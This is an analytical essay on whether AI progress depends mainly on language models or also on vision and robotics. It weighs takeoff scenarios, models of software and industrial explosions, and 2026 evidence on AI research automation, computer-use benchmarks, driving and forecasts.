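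Ye and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or makes existing ones easier to bring out. If a pretrained model already finds the right answer in one attempt out of 50, training it to do so every time is very useful but doesn't add a new ability. AlphaProof is better evidence of new ability, because it found and checked proofs for new problems and could then learn from those proofs.

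The feedback has to come from the thing the model is trying to get right. A proof checker can't show what happens to a glaze in dusty light. Someone has to mix the paint, though it needn't be the model. A painter could try the mixture the model suggested and type back that it had dried too brown. Silver and Sutton count such reports from users as experience. This would be slower than using a robot in the studio and would lose whatever the painter didn't notice or couldn't describe, but it would still give a text-only model information that existing text doesn't contain.

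### The case for world models and for a body

LeCun's objection to language models concerns planning as well as the amount of data. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a system built around a world model. The system estimates the current state of its surroundings, and the world model predicts the state that would follow a possible sequence of actions. Another part of the system calculates a cost, which is high if the predicted state is far from the goal. The system looks for the sequence with the lowest cost before acting.

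Meta built a partial version, described in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The model learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from less than 62 hours of video of robot arms together with their movements. Given a picture of the goal, it could plan how to pick up and place objects in two laboratories where it hadn't trained. It learned to predict motion without any text, which supports LeCun's claim that video teaches physical skills efficiently. Its success with robot arms doesn't show whether a model like this would write any better.

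Most of LeCun's predictions are about failures outside language, such as a machine's inability to learn household tasks as quickly as a teenager learns to drive. But he has also made one argument that predicts a failure in text. If a model has a probability e of making a fatal mistake at each token, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would be right about 37 per cent of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them, which is wrong in practice for current models. *Kimi K2.5* reports that its model scored 96.1 per cent on the 2025 AIME, using an average of about 25,000 tokens per problem. Under the formula, that score would require fewer than two fatal mistakes per million tokens. It is much more likely that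 the model makes mistakes and then corrects them.

In an essay in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel argues for starting with a body. He thinks language models predict text using a huge collection of rules about symbols, which people mistake for a model of the world. For example, a person rejects the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" by thinking about the sizes of the two things. A system with no experience of either could reject it using a rule about which nouns can go inside which others, and Spiegel accepts that enough text could teach every such rule. On his account, a model could therefore handle the sentence perfectly without understanding it.

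Spiegel also responds to a well-known piece of evidence for world models. Researchers trained a network on the moves of Othello, a board game, and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal vectors. He objects that the moves of an Othello game fully determine the board, while no description fully determines a kitchen. He adds that later analysis found rules in the network that don't hold in every game. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found in their maze experiments that the model's vectors also revealed its position, even though the training text had hidden the coordinates. But a maze is as easy to write down as an Othello board, so this result doesn't answer Spiegel's objection.

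Spiegel argues that adding images and sound to a language model isn't enough, because the shared vectors into which developers map every modality leave out much of what matters about a concept, and the separate parts of the system fill in the gaps differently. An instruction such as "clear the table" can also be carried out through many movements, so training the model to give the instruction and a movement matching vectors oversimplifies how they are related. He would prefer one perceptual system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving about. He concedes that this would be less efficient and may not make commercial sense while larger versions of current models keep selling.

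Spiegel expects multimodal models to fall short at physical reasoning, planning movements and coordinating with people. He expects them to have little trouble with fluent language, and sees their skill at it as a reason to stop measuring intelligence by language. His essay therefore gives little support to the claim that language models need a body to become superhuman at language.

He does mention one failure in text, which is that vision-language models have trouble counting the letters in a word. He suggests this is partly because they can't see what they are writing. Tokens do hide the letters from a model, but it can get around this without vision by spelling the word out one letter at a time or running a line of code.

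His prediction about social coordination is harder to assess. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters did, so they can already do some socially demanding tasks through text. But typing an argument to a stranger is quite different from helping a stranger carry a sofa down a narrow staircase, where each person has to judge from a shift in weight when the other is about to turn.

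## How assumptions about takeoff decide which view matters

A model that can't help carry a sofa might still help design a robot that can. If it could do this quickly, developers would lose little by leaving robots until later. Both how quickly it could do this and the choice between the means view and the intrinsic view depend on how takeoff unfolds.

### The argument for putting language first

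The case for treating other modalities only as a means has four steps:

1. A system that works through text and code can do the work of AI researchers.
2. Vision and robot control come out of AI research, so the system can develop them.
3. It works fast enough that they arrive soon after it does.
4. People lose little by waiting for them.

If all four are true, a developer choosing training data today should ask only whether images would make the model a better researcher. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes the popular version, in which a superintelligence figures out how to build robots that perform as well as people.

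This conclusion is about what to do first, not what is worth having. If the four steps hold, even someone who wants a robot nurse most of all should put language first, because that would lead to the robot sooner.

Suppose instead that growth depends on physical work throughout. A text-only system could then go only as fast as people could dig, build and wire things for it. Vision and movement would be worth developing from the start, even if images never improved a model's perplexity.

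### Gao's two scenarios

The argument depends on language models becoming good enough to do research. In his 2021 post, Gao described two possible outcomes. Scaling laws showed the loss falling along a steady curve as developers used more computing power, but the curve has to bend somewhere because the loss can't fall below the entropy of text.

In the weak-capabilities scenario, the loss curve flattens too early, or the loss approaches its floor so slowly that getting close would cost an absurd amount. Models keep improving but never represent the world well enough to do hard intellectual work, and eventually people try something else. Gao takes this scenario seriously mainly because learning simple, common patterns reduces the loss far more than learning complex ones. Suppose that, in a 1,000-token article about sunsets, good grammar saves 2 bits on each of 200 tokens, while spotting a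 contradiction saves 10 bits once. Grammar then saves 400 bits in total, 40 times as much as spotting the contradiction. A model might memorise the name of every town on Earth before learning logic became the best remaining way to reduce its loss. Gao also allows that current architectures or training methods may be unable to learn complex reasoning.

In the strong-capabilities scenario, the loss reaches the floor, or gets near enough at an affordable cost. Once the model has learned the easy patterns, its reasoning improves quickly. People would get little warning, because the average loss would keep falling much as before. Gao thought this had a fairly good chance of happening within a few orders of magnitude of the scale of 2021 models. In that case, a large language model would be the first AI to transform the world.

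The strong scenario doesn't require images, though they could make it more likely. Gao suggests that a fast enough approach to the floor is more plausible with higher-resolution data, and the means view accepts this kind of reason for using images.

In the weak scenario, whether images would help depends on why the models fell short. If they had been able to handle text using word patterns alone, training on images might push them to represent the world, and developers who hold the means view should want a lot of images. If the architecture couldn't learn to reason, training it on images wouldn't help. Language models would remain useful tools, and people would have to judge vision and robotics by their own uses.

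Gao's argument was about pretraining, and he noted that a training objective that rewarded logical coherence would undermine it. Reinforcement learning with checked answers comes close to such an objective, because it rewards a correct proof as a whole, no matter how little the logic would have reduced the pretraining loss. The weak scenario therefore looks unlikely for mathematics and code, but it could still apply to advice about a leaking roof, which a program can't check.

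### Levelling off near human ability

In 2023, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a different reason to doubt that language models would keep improving rapidly. A model trained to predict human writing gets its abilities by emulating people, so he expects progress to slow somewhere near the level of the best human experts. He thinks it is a mistake to extrapolate the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 far beyond human ability.

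He compares a language model to a large workforce of slightly drunk experts. Further pretraining sobers them up but doesn't make them cleverer than experts. A perfect predictor of everything people might write could be much more impressive, since it would have to predict which new theories scientists were about to find convincing. But no developer can train one with existing text and finite computing power.

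Cotton-Barratt allows that models could get past this ceiling on imitation, for example by practicing with checked answers. He also describes a slower method, in which a model thinks about questions for a long time and its considered answers are used to train the next model, which then does the same. He guesses that each round would cost between $100 million and $100 billion and might produce the equivalent of years or decades of human progress, but stresses that both estimates are very uncertain. He thinks several years of transformative growth could pass before anything wilder happens.

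A takeoff this slow weakens the case for waiting. People and AI systems would work together for years, and a system that could look at a roof would be more useful during that time than one that had to ask about it. Cotton-Barratt also expects even the best text-trained model to be weak on subjects that people have rarely written about or have described badly. This is a reason to want images as a means, although he points out that a language model could instead use separate software for image processing or physics.

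The ceiling exists only because the model is predicting people. One reader replied to Cotton-Barratt that the same kind of network, trained on readings from a weather station, would reach an accuracy unrelated to how well people forecast. Video of a sunset is like the weather readings, because the camera records what the dust did to the light, whatever anyone believed about it. A model could therefore learn things from images that people don't know. The pretraining experiments give little sign so far that a model can use such knowledge to produce better text.

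### A takeoff through software alone

The four steps would go fastest in a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without any new chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Such a worker writes code, runs experiments and interprets results, but does no physical work. They expect that developers could run enough copies to soon match the work of millions of top researchers. Each improvement the copies found would let the same chips run more copies or better ones.

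Good ideas also get harder to find, which tends to slow progress. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers, or two months' work, double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down.

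Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4, and guess that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software in general. They think efficiency currently doubles about every six months, and that automated researchers might cut this to a month or two.

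These estimates can't settle the matter, because the range for image recognition includes values below 1. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models how the outcome varies with r, the initial speed-up and how far software can improve. In July 2026, two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, still treated acceleration as an open question in *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note on simple economic models.

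A more basic difficulty is that researchers need both ideas and the computing power to run experiments. Computing power was also growing rapidly while software improved, so some of the progress that r attributes to researchers may have come from the added computing power. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), noting that experimental computing power and software efficiency have both been growing by a factor of three or four a year.

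How much a shortage of chips would matter depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. A standard formula from economics describes this. If research output depends equally on the number of researchers, L, and the computing power for experiments, K, then:

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily replace the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If K and L both start at 1 and σ is 0.7, even an unlimited number of researchers would raise output only about fivefold with computing power fixed. If σ is 1 or more, output could grow without limit. Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI research, so their pessimism rests mainly on comparison with other industries.

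Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And research could shift towards improving the software around a model, which needs few large experiments. These arguments make it plausible that an explosion could start, but they give little indication of how long it would last. If the explosion did run short of chips, the next improvement would require factories, mines and power stations. A system that worked only through text could direct people to build them, but construction would go no faster than people can build.

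### What an AI researcher has to see

Erdil and Barnett also object that research takes more than abstract reasoning. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks that O*NET, an American survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists rely solely on reasoning, language or mathematics. The same was true of only one of the five most important tasks, which include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. They then used GPT-4.5 to classify the tasks of 12 research occupations and found that much of the work needs physical presence or skilled use of a computer.

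The labels are guesses, but the general point about laboratory science is hard to dispute. It applies less to AI research, most of which is done at a computer. AI researchers look at plots and screens, for example to check whether a training run has become unstable, but a text-only model can read the numbers behind a plot directly, and much research software accepts typed commands. Where only a picture exists, developers can add a vision encoder to the finished model. Even a system developing computer vision could judge its progress by comparing a program's answers with known correct answers.

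A model therefore needs access to the particular information in plots and screens, much as a translator needs to know whether a speaker is a man or a woman, but it doesn't need to learn language from images. Strictly speaking, the means view doesn't cover this use of vision, because an encoder that reads plots doesn't improve the model's language. But this use requires so little vision that it hardly changes developers' priorities.

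### How long physical ability would lag behind

Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace of research, capable robots would arrive 8 years after a language system that could do research. If the system made all the remaining work ten times faster, the wait would fall to 0.8 years, but if it made the work only 1.3 times faster, the wait would be about 6.2 years.

Robotics also involves work that may not go any faster, such as building prototypes, wearing out joints and waiting for a robot to drop things. If p is the share of the work that can't be sped up, and s is the speed-up of the rest:

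delay = 8 × [p + (1 − p)/s]

| Speed-up of the rest | No work is fixed | A tenth is fixed | Half is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 6.2 years | 6.3 years | 7.1 years |
| Tenfold | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 4.4 years |
| Unlimited | 0 years | 0.8 years | 4 years |

If half of the work cannot be sped up, making the rest ten times faster saves less than half the time, and infinitely fast thinking would save only a few months more. *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies this principle, known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, to office work. If a tenth of that work had to stay human, AI could make the whole at most ten times faster. According to the essay, published estimates of this share come from studies of how people spend their time now, not from measurements of the minimum the work requires. The current value of p may also be higher than the minimum. Robotics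 laboratories may spend half their time on physical tests today, but better simulators could reduce the number of tests they need.

A developer who believed in the intrinsic view would gain little by starting on robots early if the delay were 0.8 years, but a delay of more than four years would leave people without a great deal of nursing, building and repair. A large p also favours an early start because developers can do the slow physical work before the language system arrives. If they had spent four years collecting robot data and testing robotic hands, only the part that AI can accelerate would remain. So even someone who expects a software-driven takeoff has a reason to fund some robotics now.

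Commercial incentives may have the opposite effect. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that developers will neglect abilities unrelated to AI research for a year or two, because improvements in research ability compound. If robotics lost its best people during that period, the 8 years could lengthen before any speed-up began.

### From directed workers to robot factories

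Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect physical automation to start later than an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first. Documents and computer records already show how people do office work, while data on physical tasks are expensive to collect. Software also spreads much faster than machinery, because a developer can run millions of copies of a new model almost at once, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make millions of them.

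Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that it can follow what they do and advise them, for example by telling a roofer which tile to lift next. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work could double physical output, better-run organisations could triple it, and people moving over from office jobs could double it again, for a total of roughly tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, very small machines do the building.

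Davidson and Hadshar say that AI needs only cognitive advances to direct human workers, but those advances include understanding live video. Workers could describe what they see, but they would have to stop work to do so, and they would leave out whatever they hadn't noticed. Vision would therefore matter in its own right at the start of an industrial explosion, some years before robot hands did.

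The second stage depends on how quickly robots can multiply. American factories produce about half the value of their own buildings and equipment each year, which suggests that machines making only more machines could double in about two years. AI management could shorten this, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate roughly one year with existing technology. They suggest that manufacturing experience might halve the cost of robots, and so double their growth rate, every one to five doublings.

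At that pace, there would still be a long gap between designing a capable robot and having enough of them. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and reaching about 100 million would take ten doublings. If the first doubling took a year and the doubling time halved after every third doubling, as it would with the learning rate of the economy as a whole, all ten would take about five and a half years. Manufacturers could go faster at first by converting car factories. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times might eventually fall to weeks or days, because rat and fruit fly populations can double that fast, but they describe their work as a rough note, and this is its most speculative part.

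In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later Forethought conversation, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. If it is, a software explosion that fizzled out would only delay the rapid part of takeoff until robots were ready, and vision and movement would matter more than language models' own research.

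### If most of the value is in ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs rather than research, and to be doing many of those jobs before it can take over research completely. They point out that research and development, public and private, accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity between 1988 and 2022, while about half came from giving each worker more machines, buildings and other capital. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

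They also consider a case more favourable to research, in which it accounts for all productivity growth not due to capital and labour. Even then, a 10 per cent increase in research spending would raise output by about 3 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for the same increase in labour.

Those figures describe an economy in which human researchers were scarce and expensive. They are good evidence about where companies would earn money from AI at first, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if research labour became thousands of times more abundant. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research might still be automated early. AI researchers are highly paid, so replacing them justifies an expensive system. Mistakes matter less in their work than in surgery, because one brilliant idea can make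 up for many bad ones. Few regulations protect their jobs, and AI companies already understand the work. The reply also argues that physical jobs such as nursing will be automated relatively late, and that governments competing with one another may care more about chips and weapons research than about total output.

That last point means that ordinary work could bring in most of the revenue while automated research still determined how quickly takeoff proceeded. Developers would then have reason to build vision and robotics for the revenue, without letting that work delay the better language models needed for research.

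Broad automation also wouldn't make every modality valuable at the same time. Erdil and Barnett advise AI companies to work on systems that can browse the internet and operate commercial software. Such systems need to read screens. They need hands, or the ability to see anything else, only when they move on to work in kitchens and on building sites.

### Signs of each path

We can already measure some of the signs that would distinguish these paths. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current systems automate each one, from 0 to 5. Rising ratings would show that AI was taking over research tasks, but not that research was speeding up, because the remaining tasks or a shortage of chips could still limit its pace. Evidence for a software-driven takeoff would have to include both rising ratings and faster research.

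| Trajectory | What other modalities are for | What one would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Software-driven takeoff | Improving language and code, and reading the occasional plot or screen | AI does nearly all AI research tasks, and software efficiency doubles in one or two months without more chips |
| Software progress stalls for lack of chips | Building and running chip factories and power stations | AI does most research tasks, but software improves only as fast as computing power grows |
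| Industrial explosion | Directing workers through cameras at first, then controlling robots | Output per manual worker rises sharply, and then the number of robots, which last took six years to double, doubles every year or faster |
| Broad automation | Doing jobs that need sight or movement, beginning with work on screens | AI takes over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work |
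| Levelling off near human ability | Supplying facts that people haven't written down, and doing useful work during a long takeoff | Larger models stop improving near expert level, except where a program can check the answers |
| Gao's weak-capabilities scenario | Uses of their own, and perhaps pushing models to represent the world | Models write fluently but go on failing at research, however much text and computing power they get |

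## Whether language ability or physical ability is arriving first

In 2026, AI systems are much further along at research in text and code than at operating a computer through its screen. Physical ability seems to be improving more slowly still, although the main comparison relies on a single make of self-driving car. We would expect this order at the start of a software-driven takeoff, but it is only weak evidence for one, because Davidson and Hadshar expect physical automation to come later even in an industrial explosion. The speed of research inside AI companies would be stronger evidence.

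### How much AI research the models do

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that the company used Epoch AI's 0-to-5 ratings of automation. The top three levels are:

- Level 3: AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
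- Level 4, or "leads": AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- Level 5: AI works with no person involved. It would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, then build, test and release the solution.

About two-thirds of the work was at level 3, and more than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above. None had reached level 5.

The jump from under 1 per cent to 26 may exaggerate how suddenly the models improved, because level 4 has a threshold. For example, if "most" means more than half, and Claude went from doing 45 per cent of each task in February to 55 per cent in August, the share of tasks it led would go from zero to 100 per cent. Anthropic also rated its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor its main figures.

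Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) made a similar claim. It announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

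OpenAI's figures on success are more informative. Between January and July, the agents' success rate rose for tasks of several lengths, according to an AI classifier that judged only tasks whose outcome it could establish. But people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown a lot too.

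Both companies chose what to count and did the counting themselves. Outsiders have little other evidence, since public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) express the same doubt in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* and propose other measures, such as capital's share of research spending. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

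Some of the most quoted figures are especially weak evidence. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic calls this a poor proxy for output. In another Anthropic study, models chose a better next research step than a human had in 64 per cent of 129 cases, but the company had picked those cases because the human's choice left room for improvement.

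Staff surveys can be inaccurate because people have trouble judging how much AI speeds them up, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warns. The review also criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking that research could accelerate a great deal before AI fully automates it. A low automation rating therefore doesn't rule out fast progress.

These reports are moderately good evidence that AI is taking over research tasks, which is half of what a software-driven takeoff requires. They are also consistent with a takeoff that later stalls for lack of chips. They show that AI is becoming able to do work in text and code before physical work, but not that a model without vision could do it, because Claude and OpenAI's models accept images.

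### Whether faster research is feeding on itself

A software-driven takeoff also requires research to speed up without more staff or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration and estimate how close AI is to it. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effort gained from better models × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

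The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency is higher when a model needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is 1.

The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 raises a model's ECI by roughly 6.5 points, so the paper uses 6.5 for the last quantity.

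Nobody has measured the middle quantity, the research effort gained from better models. For the product to exceed 1, that quantity would have to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The available figures suggest a smaller effect. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff more recently estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Meeting the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

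That conclusion is quite sensitive to the assumptions. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one cited estimate has it, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, which is below 9. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation is a useful check on claims that an explosion has begun, but it can't rule out one starting soon.

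Efficiency that triples each year doubles about every seven and a half months, and even tenfold yearly growth would mean a doubling every three and a half months. Both are slower than the one or two months that Eth and Davidson thought automated researchers might achieve. These rates also come from a period when companies were adding chips and staff. So far, there is better evidence for automation than for the acceleration that should follow it.

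Physical limits could also prevent that acceleration. Some algorithmic improvements help only when developers train larger models, so developers might have to wait for more chips before using them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Both make it more likely that software progress will stall for lack of chips, but only slightly, because companies were still adding computing power rapidly.

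Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to speed up its own development. They think near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow, and that it would be concentrated in tasks a program can check, such as software, mathematics and games. A model could become extraordinarily good at making training code run faster without learning anything about physical tasks such as mixing paint.

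A narrow acceleration would support the means view only if its results spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A system trying to improve its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which could help a great deal in robotics, where data are expensive. Without a discovery like this, AI research could advance quickly for years while the models still couldn't advise a roofer through a camera.

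### Work on screens

Researchers need a common scale to compare progress in different kinds of work. METR uses a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model has an even chance of completing. Length here means the time a skilled person takes, so a model might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths:

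odds of success = e^(−β × log₂(t/h))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β measures how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, which is a 50 per cent chance of success. On METR's software tasks β is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by a little under half. A model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 35 per cent of two-hour tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks.

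METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to existing benchmarks. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter, about two years behind, but were growing at a similar rate.

Poor vision may explain some of that lag. In a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, more than three-quarters involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But models were about as far behind on WebArena, where they can read the structure of a web page as text without needing to see it. Something besides vision must also have held them back, perhaps the difficulty of keeping track of a changing situation over many steps.

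By contrast, models could already answer more than half the questions about hour-long videos, and the length of a video hardly affected how hard the questions were. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 81.7 per cent right on videos under two minutes and 67.4 per cent on those lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give an implausibly long horizon, so METR didn't treat the measure as meaningful for video. Models' ability to understand video therefore seems to have developed well ahead of their ability to act on what a screen shows.

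The comparison is now more than a year old, and software horizons have since grown too long for METR's tests to measure reliably. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the tests contain too few tasks that long. Unlike most jobs, the tests' tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can score, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do two days of an experienced engineer's work.

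Tests of computer use have become harder too. The original OSWorld consists of simple tasks that take a person a median of about 112 seconds. People complete about 73 per cent of them, and Epoch AI reported that the best systems at the time completed a little over 40 per cent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), published in June, replaced these tasks with whole professional workflows that involve several applications, specialised software and realistic documents. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026).

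Researchers report two scores on OSWorld 2.0, which can differ widely. The binary score counts only tasks that a system completes in full. The partial score averages the credit it earns on every task. A system that did half of each task would get a partial score of 50 per cent and a binary score of zero.

| Score | Qwen-CUA | Qwen-CUA-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished in full (binary) | 18.5% | 21.2% |
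| Average credit per task (partial) | 48.4% | 53.3% |

The models' developer reported these figures in *Qwen-CUA* (2026). The larger model took an average of 207 steps per task. Its partial score suggests that it can do a good deal of office work on a screen, but an employer who gave it whole tasks would have to finish or repair about four in five of them.

METR's curve can roughly convert this result into a time horizon. If every task took 1.6 hours and β were 0.6, a model that completed 21.2 per cent of them would have a horizon of about 20 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon on software is more than 45 times as long, so the gap METR found in 2025 may not have closed. But this comparison uses different models, and part of the gap could exist because Qwen-CUA-Max is weaker in general. A fair estimate would use one model for both kinds of task.

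Other published scores on OSWorld 2.0 are hard to compare with these. *RSIAgent* (2026) tested its system on the 82 tasks that run offline, and counted one as a failure because the setup had gone wrong. *LongHorizon-Harness* let its system type commands as well as click, so the system could inspect files and process long documents without looking at the screen. A higher score therefore needn't come from better vision.

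The low rate of full completion is moderate evidence against a broad-automation takeoff that is already well under way, since Erdil and Barnett expected it to begin with browsers and commercial software. It is weaker evidence about the next few years. If METR's two-year lag holds and progress occurs at a similar rate, ordinary screen work would follow the same path as code, two years later. If companies find it profitable to have people complete tasks that models leave half finished, broad automation could begin before any model can do a whole workflow reliably.

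### Driving and robots

METR's 2025 comparison included one kind of physical work, driving a Tesla with the company's Full Self-Driving software. The time horizon for driving had been doubling about every 20 months. At that rate, it would take five years to grow about eightfold, while a software horizon that doubled every four months would take one year.

For cars, METR used the average time the software drove before a person took over. If the risk of a takeover is constant and the average time between takeovers is k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This chance falls to a half when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, so a car that averaged 100 minutes between takeovers would have a horizon of about 69 minutes.

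The records came from Tesla owners, who may switch the software on only where they expect it to work. That would make the horizon look longer than it is. Their choices could also distort the trend if they tried the software on harder roads as it improved.

METR considers this a smaller problem than its lack of data from Waymo, which is probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017. Taken literally, 2,000 miles at 30 miles an hour would take more than 60 hours, much longer than the time horizon of any 2025 language model on software tasks. METR isn't sure how to interpret the claim, but it is a reminder that a specialised machine can become good at a physical task long before a general system can do research.

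Driving is also a poor guide to robot hands. A car only has to steer, accelerate and brake without touching anything, while a robot that mixes paint or loosens a rusted bolt has to touch things constantly and respond to what it senses. METR looked at RLBench, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A time horizon for robot arms would mean very little without checking whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for robots, and METR still wanted success rates on the individual tasks to do this.

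A developer's video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't show how many attempts failed, so it can't establish how reliable the robot is. A useful test would have outsiders choose the objects and the room, count every attempt, and record each time a person moved something back into place. It would also report full and partial completion separately, as OSWorld 2.0 does, because a robot that clears most of the table but drops a glass leaves someone with broken glass to clean up.

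The Tesla figures therefore weakly support the view that physical ability is arriving later. They don't show how much later, and they are consistent with both a software-driven takeoff and an industrial explosion in which robots improve slowly at first.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts offer a way to compare progress in text with progress in robotics, because some require only one of them. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict future events, two questions ask when a general AI system will arrive. Both require a single system that meets every condition:

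| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with adversarial judges, who may send text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to, and reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages | Average 90% on questions in many subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
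| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen, after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using robotic hardware |
| Median forecast, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The gap of about four years could reflect the extra time forecasters allow for robotics, but not for vision. The "weakly general" question already requires vision, since the system has to read pictures of an exam and play a game from its screen. The model car is the only task on either list that requires handling physical objects.

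But the questions differ in other ways. A long conversation with judges who are trying to expose the system is much harder than an ordinary Turing test, and forecasters may expect it to take extra years. The "weakly general" question requires that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, and most developers have no reason to remove the rest. If forecasters expect that condition to delay the result, the gap understates the time they would add for robotics. The two medians also come from different groups of people, and the difference between them may not be the delay a typical forecaster would give.

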